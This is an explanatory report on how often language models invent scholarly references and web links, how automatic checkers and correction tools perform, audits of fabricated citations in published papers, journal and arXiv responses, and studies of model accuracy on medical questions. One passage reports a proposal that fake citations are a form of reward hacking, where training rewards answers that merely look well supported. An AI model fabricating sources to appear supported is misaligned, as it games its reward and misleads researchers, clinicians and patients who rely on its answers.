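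Accuracy depended more on how well known the paper was than on anything else the study measured. The models got 92.7% of details right for highly cited papers, 82.0% for rarely cited ones and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. For these recent papers they gave the right page numbers only 41% of the time, although they nearly always searched. The study could not determine whether a model copied a detail from a page or filled it in from memory after searching, but the large gap in accuracy suggests that the models still relied heavily on memory.

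Models can also invent web addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried the links cited by ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. If a link failed, they looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. Depending on the system, between 3.0% and 13.3% of links failed and had no archived copy, so they probably never existed. The archive is incomplete, so a missing copy isn't proof, and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats such links only as likely inventions.

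The two "deep research" agents in the test, which run many searches and write long reports, differed widely in how often they appeared to invent links. Google's, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 113 links per question and had the highest rate of probable inventions, 13.3%. OpenAI's averaged 41 links and had a rate of 3.5%. Most of its broken links had once worked. In a second test, on questions from experts in 32 fields, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links on medicine and healthcare were broken, whatever the cause, compared with 4.0% in mathematics.

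Specialised medical tools have done better in small tests. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found invented references from every AI tool it tested except OpenEvidence, an assistant for clinicians. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, which covers surgery for a birth defect of the penis, two reviewers verified all 47 of OpenEvidence's references.

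### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5 invented 51% of its references in the computer science study, while ChatGPT-5 invented 7% in the orthopaedic one. The studies covered different subjects, and ChatGPT had access to search. The requests also differed. Xu and colleagues asked for a fixed number of references, up to 30 at a time, whereas ChatGPT-5 usually gave about eight.

Models may be much more likely to invent references when asked for long lists. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a study in cardiology, found no invented references when the researchers requested up to ten. When they requested more, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references (17%), all after the eleventh in a list. Nine of these were for a new and broad topic on which the researchers had requested 22 articles, so the effects of length and topic are hard to separate.

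At the other extreme, a model can choose from papers that the user supplies. When models did this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), at most 1.2% of any model's citations in the first round matched nothing on the list. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 0.36%. In Naser's audit, where many of the requests required it to recall papers from memory, the same model's rate was 56.8%, the worst of the ten models.

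When Naser asked for recent advances, 74.1% of the models' references matched no real paper, compared with 55.0% when he asked for the most influential papers. All ten models did worse on recent work. Xu and colleagues also found that the invented share rose with publication year, from 28% of references dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025. Recent papers have had less time to accumulate mentions, and some appeared after a model's training ended.

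The rate also varies by subject, possibly for the same reason. Naser found a rate of 27% for AI and language processing, 39% for biomedicine and 50% for structural engineering, whose papers are more often behind paywalls. Within computer science, Xu and colleagues found averages ranging from 29% for research on language to 80% for digital libraries.

In Topaz and colleagues' test, the smallest model produced the fewest verifiable references for every developer with models of several sizes. Newer models aren't always better. In Naser's audit, the rate fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5. Training after pretraining could explain part of this. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) proposes that this training rewards answers that look well supported, and a fake reference looks as good as a real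 one to anyone who doesn't check.

The newest model in these tests came out in May 2026. None of the studies included Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 Carbon, the leaders on AA-Omniscience. These two probably invent fewer references, since one recalls more facts and the other rarely guesses.

The definition of an invented reference can change a rate as much as the choice of model. Naser gave each reference a score out of 100:

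score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of different words across both. A reference had to score at least 80 to count as real. Suppose a model gets the authors and year right but leaves out the second half of a twelve-word title. The similarity is 6/12, the score is 30 + 20 + 20 = 70, and the reference counts as a hallucination even though a reader could still find the paper.

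Naser also calculated the rates with a threshold of 65:

| Model | "Hallucinated", threshold 80 | "Hallucinated", threshold 65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

For all ten models together, the lower threshold cuts the rate from 42% to 17%. In a sample of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79, an automated web check judged 71 to be real. So most of what is counted as hallucination in the headline figures is garbling. On the other hand, the table probably understates the rates for pure recall, because its totals seem to include requests to pick papers from a supplied list. That would explain why the rates for both wordings, 55% and 74%, are so much higher than the overall 42%.

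None of the ten models in Naser's study gave references in 3,030 control responses, but the instructions for those responses told them not to cite anything. The control shows only that the models followed instructions, so it doesn't support Naser's conclusion that models invent references only when someone asks for them.

Other studies define hallucinated references differently. *Hallucination Rates and Reference Accuracy of ChatGPT and Bard for Systematic Reviews* (Chelli, 2024) counted a reference as hallucinated if any two of its title, first author and year were wrong. By that measure, 28.6% of GPT-4's references and 91.4% of Google Bard's were hallucinated. A model can also score well by giving vague citations. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no invented references in the hypospadias study, but 34 of its 40 citations mentioned guidelines without enough detail to identify a document.

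### How an automatic checker works

Nobody can look up hundreds of thousands of references by hand, so most of the large studies relied on programs. Xu and colleagues' CiteVerifier is typical in its first four steps:

1. It parses the reference, splitting the text into authors, title, journal and year. If the usual software fails, a language model tries instead.
2. It searches for the title, first among its own earlier results, then in DBLP (an index of computer science) and Google Scholar, and finally on the open web.
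3. It compares the title with each result, counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, and converts this to a similarity between 0 and 1.
4. It accepts the reference if the best similarity is above 0.9, which allows for a difference of a word or two in a long title.

About 0.4% of references from real papers scored 0.9 or less, compared with 50.3% of those that models generated. Some checkers also compare the authors, year and DOI, and some replace wrong details with those in the database.

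When most references are real, even a very low rate of false alarms can mean that most alarms are false. Xu and colleagues ran CiteVerifier on 2.2 million references in published papers, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen assistants spent about a month checking these and found that 1,301 were real papers, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Fewer than one in a thousand good references had set off an alarm, yet 71% of the alarms were false. False alarms typically result from misread text and works that the databases do not cover.

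Most checkers are much less precise than this. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested several on 1,119 references, some correct and some with planted or real errors, including garbled details. The last column below applies each checker's rates to 1,000 references, 10 of them bad.

| Checker | Bad references caught | Good references flagged | Correct and false alarms per 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
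| DOI lookup only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 2 and 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% | 5 and 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% | 9 and 159 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% | 9 and 695 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 10 and 473 |
| bibtex-updater, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 10 and 37 |

Giving GPT-5.1 access to databases raised its detection rate from 84% to 97% but also increased its false alarms, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found nothing. The setup in the last row works better because bibtex-updater, a program with fixed rules, settles the clear cases and passes only the uncertain ones to the model. But the same researchers developed both the program and the test, and they treat its score as an upper limit.

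Most of the language models also flagged too many papers published after their training ended. Reminding a model of its cutoff date reduced these false alarms, but mostly by making it abstain. In an earlier test by Xu and colleagues, 13 models judged 50 valid and 50 invalid references and were right only 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5 recognised 8 of the 50 valid ones.

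Checkers miss errors in the details they don't compare. CiteVerifier compares only titles, so it accepts a real title with made-up co-authors, which was the usual fault in the verifiable references that Topaz and colleagues studied. A DOI lookup accepts a working DOI attached to the wrong paper. None of these checkers can catch a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim.

A cruder method, which needs no database, is to repeat the request and see which references recur. When a model gave the same reference in at least two of three attempts, Naser could match it to a real paper 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for references that appeared only once. The first figure may be too high if it includes the requests with supplied lists. But Xu and colleagues also found that real references recurred more often than invented ones, which fits Agrawal and colleagues' finding that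 models give inconsistent answers about papers they have made up.

### How much correction helps

Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool called clibib for the fifth step. Given a DOI or similar identifier, it fetches the paper's record from databases such as Crossref, the main registry of DOIs for scholarly work, without using a language model to write any of the details. If the record's title differs too much from the one in the model's entry, the entry stays unchanged. Otherwise the model replaces its details with those in the record.

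With this procedure, the share of entries that were entirely correct rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of details that had been correct. But the experiment had two advantages that a user wouldn't have. The lookup started from the web address or DOI in the researchers' own files, so it didn't depend on the model finding the right paper. The researchers had also used clibib to compile much of the answer key, so they were partly checking the tool against its own output.

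A second version was closer to ordinary use because the model had to find the identifier and call the tool itself. GPT-5 got 69.2% of entries entirely correct, up from 46.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 70.4%, up from 53.0%. However, 4.8% of correct details became wrong or went missing. The tool fixed about half of the missing details but only 18% of the made-up ones and 15% of those taken from another paper. If the model identifies the wrong paper, it looks up the wrong record.

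Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch let models check their web links with a tool named urlhealth and revise their answers. The share of links confirmed broken fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Between 10% and 20% of links remained unclassified, mostly because sites blocked the program or required payment. When a sample of these was opened in a real browser, about nine in ten led to a page. The much smaller GPT-5-nano benefited little from the tool. After up to 14 rounds of correction, 7.5% of its links were still broken, because it kept proposing addresses that the checker had already rejected.

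## How far have invented references spread into published research?

Invented references have appeared in journals, conference proceedings and at least one government report. Two audits from 2026 each covered about 2.5 million papers. One found 4,046 invented references over three years, and the other estimated 146,932 for 2025 alone. Both audits show the number starting to climb steeply in 2024, and most of the difference between their totals comes from different counting methods.

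### The Lancet audit

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who also led the test of 26 models, and colleagues published the smaller count in a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The team took 2.5 million papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 from PubMed Central's open-access collection, a free archive of full biomedical articles. These papers contained about 126 million references. The team checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it lists.

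A program fetched the record for each identifier and compared it with the details in the reference. If the two differed too much and filters found no harmless reason, it searched for the cited work in PubMed, Crossref, Google Scholar and OpenAlex, an open index of research. The reference counted as an ordinary error if the work turned up under a different identifier, and as invented if the work didn't turn up at all.

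The 4,046 invented references were in 2,810 papers. They make up about 1 in 24,000 of the references checked, but the rate is rising quickly. In 2023, 1 paper in 2,828 contained at least one, compared with 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The number of invented references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

The checker had a precision of 91%, so about 9 in 100 of the references it flagged as invented were probably real. That means roughly 3,680 were invented and 360 were false alarms. The false alarms can't explain the rise. Spread evenly over all the papers, they come to about 1.5 per 10,000 papers, which is a large part of the 2023 rate but a tiny part of the 2026 rate. Without them, the increase would be steeper, from about 2.5 to about 55 per 10,000 papers.

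Precision also doesn't show how many invented references the checker missed. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) lists as a limitation that the team estimated precision but not recall, the share of invented references that the checker caught. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, called the findings serious but complained that the letter gave too little detail about its methods. Her comments appear in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, published by Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retracted papers.

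Review articles had the highest rate, 16.7 per 10,000 papers compared with 10.6 for other types. Reviews usually have longer reference lists, which could explain some or all of the difference. Doctors often read reviews instead of the original studies, so errors in them may do more harm. Most affected papers (91%) had only one or two invented references, but in a 2025 article on surgical techniques for diverting urine, 18 of 30 references were invented. Each invented reference fitted the article's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

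According to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit, which leaves about 45 that they had corrected, retracted or otherwise dealt with.

### Why the other count is so much larger

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references in papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint collections, arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law), and from a random 10% of recent papers in PubMed Central.

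They searched for the title of every reference, whether or not it had an identifier, and found 95.1% of the titles. They then had a language model remove entries that were probably not academic works, extracted the remaining titles again and repeated the search, which left 1.54% unmatched. They looked for these in Google Scholar.

Even before ChatGPT came out, some references couldn't be matched because of misread text and gaps in the databases. The share of unmatched references stayed fairly stable until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues use it as a baseline and count only the excess as invented. If 0.5% of references had gone unmatched before and 0.8% did now, for example, they would estimate that 0.3% were invented.

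| Collection | Papers | Excess, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (sample) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central sample contained only about 270,000 references a month, and 0.27% of that is about 700. The figure of 8,140 must therefore be an estimate for the whole archive, and it makes up nearly two-thirds of the monthly total. The annual figure of 146,932 also assumes that the trends up to August continued until December.

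Including preprints explains only part of the gap between the two audits, because their rates for PubMed Central also differ. The Lancet audit found 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. It checked about 39 references per paper, so about 0.013% of references were invented. Zhao and colleagues' rate is 0.27%, about 20 times as high.

The most likely reason for the difference is that Topaz's team excluded the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier (HealthDay, 2026). An invented paper has no entry in PubMed, so a reference to it can have a working identifier only if the number belongs to another paper. Most invented references are therefore probably among those excluded. If Zhao and colleagues' rate is right and all the invented references that Topaz's team missed are in the excluded group, about 1.1% of that group would be invented, which is plausible.

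The *Nature* news team's check also suggests that the Lancet count is far too low. The team started with more than 4,000 publications from 2025, checked the 100 most suspicious by hand, and confirmed that 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist. Those 65 are about 1.6% of the whole sample, seven times the Lancet audit's rate for the same year, and don't include any cases among the papers not checked by hand. Naddaf and Quill extrapolate from this rate to estimate that more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications from 2025 have such references.

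Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high or too low. If authors now cite more works that databases don't cover, or more papers too new to be indexed, the estimate will be too high because the excess will include real references. It could also miss invented references, because the method accepts a title that several papers cite even if nobody can find the work. The Lancet count is best read as a minimum, and their larger figure as a rough estimate of the true scale.

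### Language models, paper mills and ordinary mistakes

The Lancet audit distinguishes invented references from ordinary mistakes case by case, but can't determine who or what invented them. Topaz and colleagues mention language models, deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent papers or places on their author lists, as possible sources. Some of what they found looks like the work of a mill. For example, the same two people were core authors on 11 papers in one surgical journal in 2025. Together, those papers had 15 invented references on subjects as varied as gene editing and gut bacteria.

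The timing points to language models, though less clearly than Topaz and colleagues suggest. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but the steep rise began in mid-2024. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay partly to the 100 to 200 days that journals take to publish a paper. But Zhao and colleagues found a similar delay on preprint servers, where papers can appear without waiting for peer review. They suggest that the rise came when models gained search and research tools that could compile references automatically.

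Their baseline removes ordinary mistakes from the total, provided that people make them about as often as before. To test the link with language models, they estimated from the wording of abstracts how much authors had used them. Subfields of arXiv with higher estimated use had more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44, so estimated use accounts for about a fifth of the variation between subfields). Individual papers showed the same pattern. This still doesn't rule out paper mills, which can also use language models.

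Most of the affected papers appear to be ordinary papers with a few invented references, rather than wholesale fabrications. On arXiv, the share of papers with a few unmatched references, up to 10% of the list, rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The likeliest explanation is that researchers accept a few of a model's suggestions without checking them. Inexperience seems to play a part. In arXiv papers with hallucinated references, the last author had published 62% fewer earlier papers than in comparable papers. In PubMed Central the difference was 27%.

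Authors can also end up with invented references when they start from real ones. In July 2026 the journal *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain by two researchers in Israel. They had asked Microsoft Copilot to format references from a list of PubMed identifiers and had not checked the output, according to 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* ("Whose fault?"). Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. A database lookup would have returned the right record for each identifier.

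### Computational linguistics conferences

Invented references also appear in papers by researchers who study language models. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, the main conferences on computer processing of language. The papers contained 741,656 references. A program picked out those that mentioned arXiv or the field's conferences and flagged 4,104 whose titles it could not match. The researchers then checked each paper's flagged references by hand, stopping if they found an invented one.

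The search found 295 papers with at least one invented reference, 20 from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At EMNLP 2025, the share reached 3.7%. More than 100 of the affected EMNLP papers were in the main conference or its companion volume, *Findings*, rather than in workshops with less demanding review. The true number is probably higher, since the search skipped references to other journals and conferences. But a reference counted as invented if the closest real paper differed in at least two important details, such as title and authors, so some may be badly garbled references to real papers.

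Only 5% of papers with one flagged reference contained an invented reference, compared with 77% of papers with four or more flagged. Sakai and colleagues advise against punishing authors automatically, because an author may have copied a bad entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager.

Invented references have seen a similar rise in computing education research, from a smaller base. *Testing Our Foundations* confirmed 3 hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's largest conference, SIGCSE TS, and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

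### Routes to guidelines, policy and training data

An invented reference could affect patients if a review cites it and a clinical guideline then relies on that review. There is good evidence that reviews cite invented references. Topaz told Columbia Nursing that other papers already cite some of the invented works and that some appear in systematic reviews that inform care, but he gave no number or example. Their influence on guidelines is conjecture, since the audit identifies no guideline that relied on an invented reference.

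A guideline developer who searched for an invented paper would usually discover that it doesn't exist, so Topaz goes too far in arguing that the developer "has no way of knowing". A systematic review also needs each study's results, and an invented reference has none to extract. An invented reference is more likely to go unnoticed when someone copies a background statement and its citation from an earlier paper.

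Guidelines sometimes cite real papers that are unreliable. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) covers an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network, a scheme for selling authorship that was presented as a research network. Patents, guidelines and policy documents frequently cited these papers. Guideline writers therefore don't filter out every unreliable source, but because these papers exist, the analysis isn't evidence that guidelines cite invented ones.

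In May 2025 a US presidential commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health. The news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies it cited did not exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety whose listed first author, the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, said she had not written it. Officials described the faults as formatting errors and issued a corrected version. Zhao and colleagues cite the report as a case of hallucinated content in government policy. The case shows that invented references can get through official drafting, but not that they changed any of the commission's conclusions.

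Invented references could also enter the training data of later models. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers often train models on the same open-access papers, and they expect future models to learn today's hallucinations. The 26 models that Topaz and colleagues tested hardly ever repeated published invented references, which is some evidence against this prediction, but those models may not have been trained on the papers containing them.

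Search engines already contain some of these references. Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growning number of such entries for publications that do not exist. A reader who checks a reference there may take the entry as proof that the work exists. It is safer to look for the text itself or the journal's page.

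### How publishers, conferences and arXiv respond

Many publishers now screen references before peer review. IOP Publishing, for example, screens submissions to all the journals it owns. Penalties differ between publishers. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts to their authors when references are problematic, and usually rejects a manuscript if those references make up more than a small proportion of the total or undermine the work. Springer Nature told *Nature* that it withdraws submissions found to contain hallucinated references, while Wiley said it may raise minor problems with the author. PLOS was still exploring its options in May 2026, and it doesn't automatically treat an invented reference as misconduct, because misconduct by definition involves intent.

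Individual editors can be stricter. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references, and she bars the authors from resubmitting the work. Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial on academic freedom after the journal editors who wrote it could not explain its fake references.

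The machine-learning conference ICLR had the firm GPTZero screen more than 700,000 references in submissions for 2026. The software flagged 9,000 references in about 1,000 manuscripts for people to check. The organisers rejected every manuscript in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference, but did not disclose how many there were.

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output. 404 Media reported that examples include hallucinated references and leftover remarks from the chatbot. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that an author can apply for reinstatement after the ban but may then have to submit only peer-reviewed work, typically for the next three papers. All co-authors share responsibility if they consented to be listed. Times Higher Education's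 *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

Zhao and colleagues studied 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and found that the rate of hallucinated references was 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references got past the moderators, who were not checking reference lists systematically. The moderators' workload has since grown, with submissions nearly doubling from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports these figures and announces a tighter limit on submissions per author as a stopgap.

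It is less clear how many invented references journals catch. Grounded AI, which sells a reference checker to publishers, finds about ten times as many suspect references in submissions as in published work, which suggests that publishers stop most of them. Yet when Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals, 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. Both findings could be true, because the preprint figure covers only papers that journals accepted. Journals may reject many of the worst manuscripts but remove few of the invented references from the papers they publish.

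Experts disagree on what journals should do about a published paper with an invented reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue in a commentary on the Lancet audit that journals should retract any such paper. Topaz and David Resnik, a research-integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, think retraction should depend on how much the paper relies on the reference. Their approach makes more sense for a paper with one incidental invented reference, but it requires the journal to read the paper, while automatic retraction requires only a database search.

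### Are invented references the easy part?

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research ethics at Northwestern University, called the Lancet audit "simplistic" and its subject "low-hanging fruit". He thinks references that exist but are inaccurate, biased or incomplete are a bigger problem, and that nobody can yet detect them reliably. Zhao and colleagues largely agree, and rank checking whether a reference exists among the easiest problems in detecting hallucinations.

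Faulty references to real works are more common than invented ones. Topaz and colleagues cite earlier reviews which found errors in about one in four references in medical journals, whereas an estimated 0.27% of references in PubMed Central are hallucinated. Many of those errors are trivial, such as a wrong page number, and the comparison doesn't show that language models have made unsupported citations more common.

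Zhao and colleagues have some evidence that models influence more than the invented references. In papers with hallucinated references, the real references also favoured prolific and highly cited authors more than the references in similar papers did. This suggests that a model chose some of the real references too, and an author who didn't notice that one cited paper didn't exist may not have read the others.

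Invented references may also become rarer. In a test of 100 references, the librarian Aaron Tay found that specialised research tools almost never invent them, because the tools retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. He thinks the remaining problems are small errors in the details and real papers that don't support the claim. In late November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline that hallucinated references "may be a thing of the past". The two audits can't confirm this because their newest data are from February 2026, when the rate was still rising. Better tools also won't remove the invented references already in published papers.

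## How reliable are model answers to medical questions?

A medical answer can do harm even if it cites no sources, most simply by getting a fact wrong. People who take the drug methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis take it once a week, and a wrong answer that led them to take the same dose every day could kill them. Outdated guidance is harder to spot because it was once correct. Doctors used to recommend daily aspirin to many healthy older people to prevent a first heart attack, but since 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force has advised people aged 60 or over not to start. A model's training data may include far more text from before that change than from after it.

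A model can also go wrong by answering a misleading question as asked. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) give examples in *MHB*, a test built from misleading medical questions. In one, a user asks what a tumour's "CRHI" would be and how it should guide treatment. No such index exists, so a model that discusses it as if it were real has accepted a false premise. In another, an assistant has blamed a user's severe chest pain and sweating on stress, and the user asks how best to rest. An answer that gave only tips on resting might be accurate, but it would omit the warning that this could be a heart attack and that the user should call an ambulance.

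Sometimes every fact in a model's answer is right but the reasoning that connects them is wrong. Suppose a patient developed a rash on Monday and started an antibiotic on Tuesday. A model might blame the antibiotic because antibiotics can cause rashes, but this rash appeared before the patient took the drug. Tests of recall such as AA-Omniscience, which includes health questions, would miss this kind of error because each question tests a single fact.

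### General and medical models

Bad reasoning may now be the main problem in the better models. In the revised version of *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), Kim and colleagues report that physicians traced 64% to 72% of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, rather than to gaps in knowledge.

The study compared seven general models with four trained specially for medicine. The median share of answers free of hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The reported test statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings of a general model with a medical one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6%, and over 97% when asked to reason step by step. MedGemma, Google's medical model, scored between 28.6% and 61.9%.

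Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from broad knowledge and strong reasoning rather than from narrow medical training. Their comparison can't quite show this, because the medical models were also weaker to begin with. Several were adapted from Meta's early Llama models and had 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a small fraction of the number in a leading model. A fairer test would compare a strong model with a medically trained copy.

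The 76.6% is also not a rate for medical advice. The seven tasks come from an existing test called Med-HALT, and only three involve medical reasoning. In those, a model has to judge whether a suggested answer is right, notice that none of the options is right, or recognise a nonsensical question. In the other four, it has to match PubMed links and numbers to paper titles or abstracts, which tests its memory for references.

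General models also beat commercial tools for clinicians in a 2026 study in *Nature Medicine*. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4% of US medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On open-ended health conversations, GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, while the two clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%.

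Both sets of questions are public, so the general models may have seen some of them in training. The clinical tools are also designed for looking things up, and graders who reward completeness give fewer points to short answers to narrow queries. But the general models also won a third comparison, which used real queries from physicians and is less open to these objections. All of OpenEvidence's references in the hypospadias study were real, so a tool can cite real papers reliably and still give answers that graders find worse.

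### Made-up details in the question

Licensing exams don't normally ask about diseases that don't exist, but patients misremember the names of tests and doctors copy errors from old notes. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, tested what models do with such errors. They wrote 300 case descriptions, each with one invented laboratory test, physical or scan finding, or disease, and had physicians check them. Six models answered every case three times, for a total of 5,400 answers: with ordinary settings, with a warning added, and with the randomness in their word choice turned off. An answer counted as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the invented detail, for example by interpreting the result of a test that doesn't exist.

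Without the warning, the models did this in roughly 50% to 82% of cases. Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes the warning as a one-line reminder that some of the information might be inaccurate. The warning reduced the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, from 53% to 23%. Turning off the randomness made no significant difference.

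A one-sentence warning from the user helps a good deal, but GPT-4o still accepted almost one in four invented details. The warning might also make the model question real but rare tests. This experiment couldn't detect that, because every case contained something false, so a model that questioned everything would have appeared to improve.

All six models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. In 2026 Omar's group published a follow-up study on false claims in clinical notes and social media posts. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a summary of the study, reports that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions.

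Lu and colleagues' test is larger and includes more kinds of error. They started with realistic health conversations and summaries of published patient cases, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro add "hallucination traps". In the conversations, Gemini rewrote earlier messages so that the user's final question was based on bad information. It left the case summaries unchanged but wrote questions about information they didn't contain, such as the result of a scan that the summary never mentions. It also wrote marking criteria for each trap. Sixty physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed the 4,695 items, with at least two physicians reviewing each item, and sent back any whose criteria didn't fit.

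A second model, DeepSeek-R1, then marked the answers. The hallucination rate is the share of criteria that a model's answers failed.

| Model | Conversations | Case summaries | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 34.6% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.7% | 32.3% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.4% | 36.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.7% | 53.3% | about 48% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.3% | about 48% | 57.5% |
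| Qwen3-235B | 51.3% | 62.4% | 59.0% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the others, which imply that the case summaries supply about 70% of the criteria.)

Every item contains a trap, so these are not error rates for ordinary questions. Some of the criteria also cover more than hallucination. For the invented CRHI, an answer must reject the index and discuss the patient's kidney function to get full marks, so a model that rejected the index but left out kidney function would still add to its "hallucination rate". The physicians checked the questions and the criteria, but DeepSeek-R1 marked the answers. Both it and Gemini were among the models tested, and either could have had an advantage. The test also provides little evidence about outdated guidance, which features in only 96 of the items.

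Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tried to separate dangerous errors from the rest. In May and June 2026, they asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-4o, the same 100 orthodontics questions without web search. Forty-five contained an invented appliance, treatment, study or other detail. Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) included something unsupported, most often a citation that the checking program couldn't verify. Only 65 (13.0%) included an error that could change a patient's treatment.

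The models' rates ranged from 73% to 100% on the first measure but only from 10% to 16% on the second. The serious errors were concentrated in the same questions for every model. A buyer who chose a model for its low overall rate would mostly be getting better citations.

The 13% is an unreliable estimate of how often answers are dangerous, though. By design, nearly all the serious errors could occur only on the 45 trick questions. If all 65 serious errors occurred there, the rate on those questions was 65 out of 225 answers, or 29%. On the ordinary questions, the program searched for just four outdated claims, and orthodontists judged only the answers it had flagged for unsupported numbers. The count would have missed other bad advice. The program also accepted an answer about a fake treatment if it expressed any doubt.

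### Emergencies in ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for consumers with health questions. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested its advice on how urgently a person needs care (triage). According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, a summary of their paper in *Nature Medicine*, clinicians wrote 60 cases from 21 areas of medicine. The researchers presented each case in 16 versions, yielding 960 answers.

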